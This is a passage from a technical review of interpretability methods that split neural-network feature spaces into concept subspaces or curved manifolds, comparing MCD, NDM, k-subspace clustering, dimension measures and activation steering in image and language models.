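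MCD-SSC-ortho rotates the subspaces one at a time, which is probably a greater problem because it favours the first subspace. Suppose a dog's head and fur are directions 60° apart, an image contains both equally, and the class weights point midway between them. If MCD keeps the head direction and rotates the fur direction until the two are orthogonal, the head gets 75% of the relevance and the fur 25%. Rotating both directions outwards by 15° also makes them orthogonal, but gives each 50%.

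DRSA adjusts all its subspaces together, and its objective penalises solutions in which one subspace takes nearly everything. So MCD's orthogonal variant may have failed more because of how it finds its subspaces than because they are orthogonal.

Even a balanced orthogonal solution would lose the similarity between head and fur. The two experiments also used different networks, layers and tests. Running DRSA on MCD's ten classes, or making all of MCD's subspaces orthogonal at once, could settle the question.

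### Dividing the space by nearest neighbours

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* also divides the whole space into orthogonal subspaces, without using the prediction. It assumes that features in the same subspace are mutually exclusive, like wool and metal, while features in different subspaces vary independently and combine by addition.

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) learns a rotation of the space and splits the rotated coordinates into groups. For each vector and each group, it finds the nearest other vector using only that group's coordinates. Training minimizes the total distance to these nearest neighbors.

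This method easily handles the four patches that SSC failed on. In the texture plane, wool in sunlight coincides with wool in shade, and in the lighting plane it coincides with metal in sunlight. Every patch likewise has a neighbour at distance 0 in each plane, so the correct division has the lowest possible total. If we instead pair the wool channel with sunlight and the metal channel with shade, each patch is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour in both planes.

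NDM starts with many small subspaces and merges two if they share too much information. The researchers tested it on GPT-2 Small, a language model, using tasks whose internal workings were already partly known. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from another input and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (fully concentrated), NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for a random division. These results use NDM's best settings, and the SAE clusters did better on some individual tests.

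In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, NDM found a 256-dimensional subspace that mainly affected whether the model used facts learned in training, and a 64-dimensional one that mainly affected whether it used facts stated in the prompt. The paper lists the assumption of strong orthogonality as a possible reason some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

NDM seems best suited to attributes that always have some value, such as lighting or the current word. It is less suited to concepts that are usually absent. A network may recognise thousands of objects, and giving each its own orthogonal subspace would soon use up the available dimensions.

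### Clustering directions instead of activations

SSC's assumption might cause less trouble if we applied it to the directions in an SAE's dictionary instead of to feature vectors. Levinson (2026) clusters these directions in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Even if an activation is the sum of a wool direction and a sunlight direction, each direction can still belong to a single group. The activation then splits into one part for each group with active directions.

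Levinson uses k-subspace clustering, which resembles k-means but replaces each centre with a subspace. It aims to divide the directions so that each group lies close to its own low-dimensional subspace. The method still depends on the SAE, because a concept missing from the dictionary can't appear in any cluster.

In a test with a small transformer, every token combined information from five independent sources. The method recovered all five in separate clusters, with an average R² of 0.61 at the best settings, although individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. This test is closer to practice than the one by Fel and colleagues, because the transformer learned how to represent the sources and the vectors weren't constructed as sums to suit the method.

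In Gemma-2-9B, Levinson looked for clusters whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as it might if the model gave weight to several possibilities at once, and found thirteen. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did on at least one of two sets of samples. According to the text and the numbers in the results table, none of three random clusters passed this test, but according to the table's caption, one did.

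Steering gave weaker support because the random clusters scored about as well as most of the real ones. Levinson also tested only one layer of one large language model. For image classifiers, a useful next experiment would be to cluster the directions of an SAE trained on ResNet50's feature vectors, then apply MCD's joint split and relevance formula to the resulting subspaces. Comparing these with subspaces from ordinary SSC would show how much the single-assignment assumption hurts the results in practice.

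## Are concepts flat, and how many dimensions do they have?

A subspace is flat and has no edges. If it contains a vector, it also contains every multiple of that vector, including its opposite. But a concept's feature vectors may occupy only a small part of the subspace, such as a curve, a cone or a patch.

### A container larger than its contents

In the toy network with channels for fabric, red and blue, every shirt patch is a non-negative mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). These mixtures fill a 60° wedge, one-sixth of the shirt plane. The rest of the plane includes (−2, −1, −1), the opposite of the purple shirt, but a layer that sets negative values to zero can't produce that vector.

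The share of a subspace's directions that a concept's members occupy shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. If the members of a 44-dimensional concept were mixtures of 44 perpendicular patterns, with no negative amounts, they would occupy one in 2⁴⁴ of the directions, or about one in 18 trillion.

Other concepts may lie along a curve, like the ring of hues, or in a patch centred away from the origin. A point near the middle of the ring is in the same plane as the hues but matches none of them. MCD would treat it as a weak example of the concept.

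The empty regions of a concept's subspace can be a problem because part of a feature vector may land in them. The parts that MCD produces can have negative entries even when the whole feature vector has none, so a concept's part may not resemble any of the vectors that defined the concept.

### Why flatness matters less at the last layer

MCD defends linear subspaces on the grounds that only an average and a weighted sum follow ResNet50's last convolutional layer. This is a good argument for using linear subspaces to divide up the class score. The shirts' plane contains everything about them that can affect a weighted sum, whether they fill the plane or only a ring in it.

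The concept may still fill only part of the plane, and the classifier may treat different parts of the plane differently. Suppose a class has the weights (1, 0, 0). The purple shirt adds 2 to its score, and the opposite vector subtracts 2. Both have an activation of 2.45, so only their relevance distinguishes them. Similarly, if all classes have the same bias and a vector gives one class the highest score, the opposite vector gives that class the lowest.

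The defence fails at earlier layers, where later layers can use a concept's shape. Suppose the hues lie on a ring of radius 1, and a later filter takes the dot product with the direction for green, subtracts 0.9 and sets negative results to zero. The filter responds only to hues within 26° of green. The network uses this arc of the ring as a feature, but any linear subspace that contains the arc also contains the rest of the ring. SSCCD is applied at such layers, so the defence doesn't apply to it.

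### Concepts as curved shapes

In December 2024, two of MCD's three authors tried dropping the assumption altogether. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, define a concept as a manifold, a shape that looks flat close up but can bend overall, like a circle or the surface of a ball. They represent it by its member vectors instead of a basis, and find it as follows:

1. Take about 316,000 feature vectors of 768 numbers each, one per image, from a quarter of the ImageNet training set.
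2. Compress each vector to 50 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. Group the results with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones and keeps those that persist over a wide range of density thresholds. The groups can have any shape, and vectors in sparse regions count as noise.
4. Score how strongly each vector belongs to each group, based on its distance from the group's densest points and how far it is an outlier.

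The researchers aimed to compare layers and models, not to explain predictions. They studied four vision transformers with the same architecture. One learned from class labels, one (CLIP) from images with text, and two (DINO and MAE) from images alone.

They tested the definition with a sanity check. Neighbouring layers of a network should represent images more similarly than distant ones. To compare two layers, the researchers took pairs of vectors and checked whether the two members of each pair belonged together to the same degree in both layers. They then counted how often a layer's closest match was a direct neighbour. The table gives averages over the four models, with the range in brackets:

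| Concepts | Image patches | Summary vector of the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Manifolds | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) | 0.90 (0.75–1.00) |
| k-means | 0.90 (0.81–1.00) | 0.73 (0.50–0.91) |
| MCD | 0.81 (0.70–0.90) | 0.20 (0.16–0.33) |
| PCA directions | 0.74 (0.45–1.00) | 0.58 (0.33–0.75) |

Manifolds did best overall, though PCA beat them on DINO's patches. Each model has about a dozen layers, so a difference of 0.1 corresponds to roughly one layer. K-means, which assumes round groups, came close on patches, so curvature probably added little there.

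MCD scored very poorly on the summary vectors. It got 0.16 on three of the four models, while matching layers at random would get two out of twelve right on average, or 0.17. But Vielhaben and colleagues used MCD in an unusual way. They had it look for as many concepts as HDBSCAN had found across all 1,000 classes, presumably far more than the handful it normally finds for one class. As with Swin-T, at most 17 concepts of 44 dimensions each would fit in 768 channels.

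The scoring may also have hurt MCD. The researchers set negative projections to zero, because a vector that points away from a concept shouldn't count as containing it. This makes sense for a single direction, but a projection onto a plane has no single sign. If they clipped each coordinate separately, they would have erased the information that a blue shirt is blue, because its coordinate along (0, 1, −1) is negative.

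So the check shows that manifolds summarise these layers well, but it is weak evidence that concepts are curved. A more informative test would keep HDBSCAN's groups and describe each one both as a curved shape and as a flat region.

Manifolds also have practical drawbacks. They have no basis, so there is no obvious way to split a class score among them. HDBSCAN classified a fairly large share of the vectors as noise, which the researchers think may be due to thin sampling. In the later layers of the model trained on labels, UMAP distorted distances more and repeated runs agreed less. MCD's main experiments use the last layer of such networks, so manifolds may be hardest to find in the layer where they would have to replace MCD's subspaces.

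Crabbé and van der Schaar had already proposed a nonlinear definition of concepts, called concept activation regions, in 2022. Their method trains a kernel classifier, which can draw a curved boundary, on labelled examples of a concept. This defines the concept as a region of feature space, which needn't contain the opposite of each of its vectors. Vielhaben and colleagues credit the method with improving on linear concepts, but, like TCAV, it requires a person to choose the concept first.

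### One angle in six dimensions

The clearest example of a curved concept comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Some of its early channels respond to curved lines, each over a narrow range of orientations. SAE directions split the full range of orientations in a similar way. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that responds to curves at every orientation.

They then rotated an artificial curve through a full turn and recorded the block's contribution m at each angle θ. The result is a closed loop, which they decomposed into Fourier modes:

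m(θ) = average + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

The vectors a_ω and b_ω span a plane, in which the loop goes round ω times for each full rotation of the curve. The first mode accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The second accounts for 18% and is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120°. Together they account for 89%.

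Fourier modes can describe any loop, so the researchers checked that the higher modes weren't artefacts. They kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced the rest with noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes then held only 0.04% each.

A single number, the angle, determines the position on this loop, so the manifold has one dimension. But its first three modes each occupy a plane, so together they span six dimensions. A large subspace therefore doesn't imply that a concept can vary in many independent ways.

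Most of the subspace is also empty. Rotating the curve by 180° reverses the first and third modes but leaves the second unchanged, so the exact opposite of a point on the loop corresponds to no orientation.

This suggests a compromise between flat and curved concepts, in which we treat each concept as a flat subspace and separately study the shape of the activations inside it. Fel and colleagues did this with SDXL, an image generator. In the blocks for things such as hats and coffee, the activations lay on curved sheets. They fitted a grid to each sheet, and steering the generator from one grid point to the next changed the images smoothly. MCD's subspaces would allow the same kind of analysis without changing how MCD calculates relevance.

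### The shortest description

We still need to decide how large the container should be. Adding dimensions never makes the best possible reconstruction worse, so reconstruction quality alone can't settle this. Fel and colleagues instead used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. For a dictionary of G blocks, of which k are active, it is

log₂(number of ways to choose k blocks from G) + bits for the coordinates + bits for the remaining error + a share of the cost of the dictionary.

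Grouping directions makes the first term much smaller. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same directions would have to choose 24 of 12,288, which takes about 247 bits.

Larger blocks leave less error to transmit but have more coordinates. Encoding a coordinate takes roughly ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where σ² is its variance and δ is the squared error allowed. A coordinate whose variance is 16 times the allowed error takes 2 bits, and one whose variance is below the allowed error takes almost none.

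To choose the accuracy, the researchers degraded DINOv3's activations and tested them on three tasks. Performance on classification and segmentation barely fell until the activations retained only about 80% of their variance, while depth estimation required about 90%.

At the 80% level, the Grassmannian featurizer had its shortest description with two to four dimensions per block, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. For the Vanilla version, the best size was one to three dimensions, so single directions did at least as well as larger blocks in some settings. The differences near the minimum were small, and the researchers trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

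The best block size also depends on the purpose. Single blocks detected ImageNet classes better than an SAE did, and their lead kept growing as the blocks got larger.

### Three dimensions or forty-four

A block may not use all the dimensions it has. To measure how many it uses, Fel and colleagues calculated the stable rank of its coordinates. If λ₁ is the variance along the strongest direction and λ₂, λ₃ and so on are the variances along the others, the stable rank is

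(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_b)/λ₁.

It is 1 if a single direction carries all the variance, and b if all b directions carry the same amount. The appendix describes the calculation in terms of the covariance matrix, so the researchers may have squared the variances first, which would give a lower value.

In DINOv3 the average stable rank levelled off near three, even when blocks could have 16 dimensions. MCD's concepts in ResNet50v2 averaged 44.

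Part of this gap may come from using different measures. MCD counts every direction whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest, presumably 5%, while stable rank gives weak directions little weight. Effective rank, another common measure, is based on the entropy of the variance shares. The table compares four measures on two invented groups. Group A has seven directions, with variances of 10, 4, 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. Group B has one direction with a variance of 1 and 43 with a variance of 0.051 each.

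| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Effective rank | 3.1 | 25 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 3 | 38 |
| MCD's rule at 5% | 4 | 44 |

Group B has about three dimensions by one measure and 44 by another, so the two published averages don't necessarily conflict. The DINOv3 results also depend on the measure. With 16 dimensions available, the effective rank was about ten for two of the three featurizers and about three for the Group Lasso version.

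Even a block with a stable rank of three may not vary in three independent ways. If the loop in each plane of the InceptionV1 concept is a circle, the block has a stable rank of about 3.4, although only the angle varies.

MCD has only about five groups per class, so each group may also contain more than one concept. A group for "shirt" might include fabric, folds, sleeves and several kinds of lighting.

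Even in a perfectly sorted group, PCA can pick up directions from other concepts present at the same places, such as lighting in a texture group. If the group's own concept and 14 others all varied across the group, and each had three dimensions, PCA could find 45 dimensions. A featurizer's block, by contrast, holds only one concept's contribution.

It isn't always clear whether a block merges two concepts. One DINOv3 block covers both cabbage and cauliflower. Images generated from points along it change gradually from leaves to florets, so the block could reasonably count as one concept or two.

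Finally, ResNet50v2 learned from class labels and has 2,048 channels in its last layer, while the DINOv3 model learned without labels and has 768. In *Beyond Scalars*, the average dimension of a concept rose markedly at the tenth layer of the transformer trained on labels, as its concepts began to separate into classes. This makes training a plausible cause, but that paper measured dimension in yet another way.

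MCD already computes the variances needed to calculate stable rank, so it would be easy to find out how much the measure matters. If MCD's groups had a stable rank near three, the measure could explain most of the gap. If their stable rank were much higher, merged concepts or the network would be more likely causes, and training a block-sparse featurizer on ResNet50v2 would help to separate those two.

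### Language models

The number of dimensions has a similarly wide range in language models. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ran PCA on the 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2's seventh layer. They needed 14 components to explain 90 per cent of the variance for prompts with words about time, and 33 for prompts with words about places.

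These counts depend on the prompts as well as the concept, because the surrounding words also affect the activations. Another sample included only the part of each activation that an SAE had linked to time, and ten components were enough.

They also tested whether different activations use different subspaces. They sorted 120,000 activations from ordinary web text into 256 clusters and ran PCA on each, keeping 16 components per cluster. They then reconstructed each of 30,000 new activations from up to 16 of these local subspaces. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the first 256 components of a single PCA on all the data.

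Both methods used at most 256 dimensions per activation, but the local method could draw them from 4,096 directions. The result supports local structure, but it doesn't show that an activation lies in just one small subspace, because each reconstruction could combine 16 subspaces.

Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that using too few dimensions can be expensive. Suppose a concept needs d dimensions and its examples have length t. If an SAE can use only k directions at a time for the concept, with k less than d, then keeping the error below ε requires at least

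C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a three-dimensional concept and one direction at a time, the exponent is 2, so halving the error quadruples this minimum. If the SAE can use three directions at once, three are enough for any accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the concept fills at least a small solid patch of directions in its subspace. The InceptionV1 loop doesn't, so the bound doesn't apply to it. When a smooth loop is covered with single directions, halving the error only about doubles the number needed, however many dimensions the loop bends through. The number of directions needed therefore depends on the concept's shape as well as on the dimension of its subspace.

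### The dimension that works best for steering

Steering tests how many dimensions are useful, which may differ from how many carry variance. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, look for directions along which examples of one concept are spread out and examples of other concepts are not. They subtract the average activation over all concepts from the concept's average activation, and keep only the part of the difference that lies in the k best directions. They add a single vector to the model whatever the value of k, so k is the number of directions used to compute that vector.

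The best number of dimensions, k, varied by model as well as by concept. For agreeableness it was 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1 in Qwen3-8B and 32 in Gemma-2-9B. For conscientiousness it was 2, 1 and 2 in the same three models.

A poor choice of k lowered scores only slightly, however. With k fixed at 32, the average scores for five personality traits were 81.2, 85.9 and 80.7 out of 100 in the three models. Choosing k separately for each trait raised them to 83.1, 86.3 and 82.4. The fixed setting still beat every competing steering method in 11 of 12 comparisons.

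In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on four tasks: spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. They grouped the examples for each task into five clusters and found that, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, 17 directions held at least 90% of the variance in every cluster. In one counting cluster, five directions were enough.

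This result is less impressive than it sounds, because 17 dimensions is a large share of the maximum possible. Each task had only 128 examples, or about 26 per cluster, and 26 vectors can span at most 26 dimensions.

The number of dimensions had almost no effect on the basic method's accuracy. Varying the number of directions kept per cluster between 1 and 4,096 changed average accuracy by at most 0.76 points, and removing the local subspaces lowered it from 68.00% to 67.67%. Most of the benefit came from choosing suitable clusters for each question.

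The subspaces became useful when Chen and colleagues weighted their directions differently for each task. When the correct task was given, accuracy reached 84.05%, compared with 77.67% for directions from one PCA over all the data. For three of the tasks, the best weighting added just one direction to the cluster's average. That direction ranked second by variance for distance, fifth for counting and sixth for spatial relations, so keeping only the first principal component would have discarded all three. Depth did best with all eight directions weighted equally.
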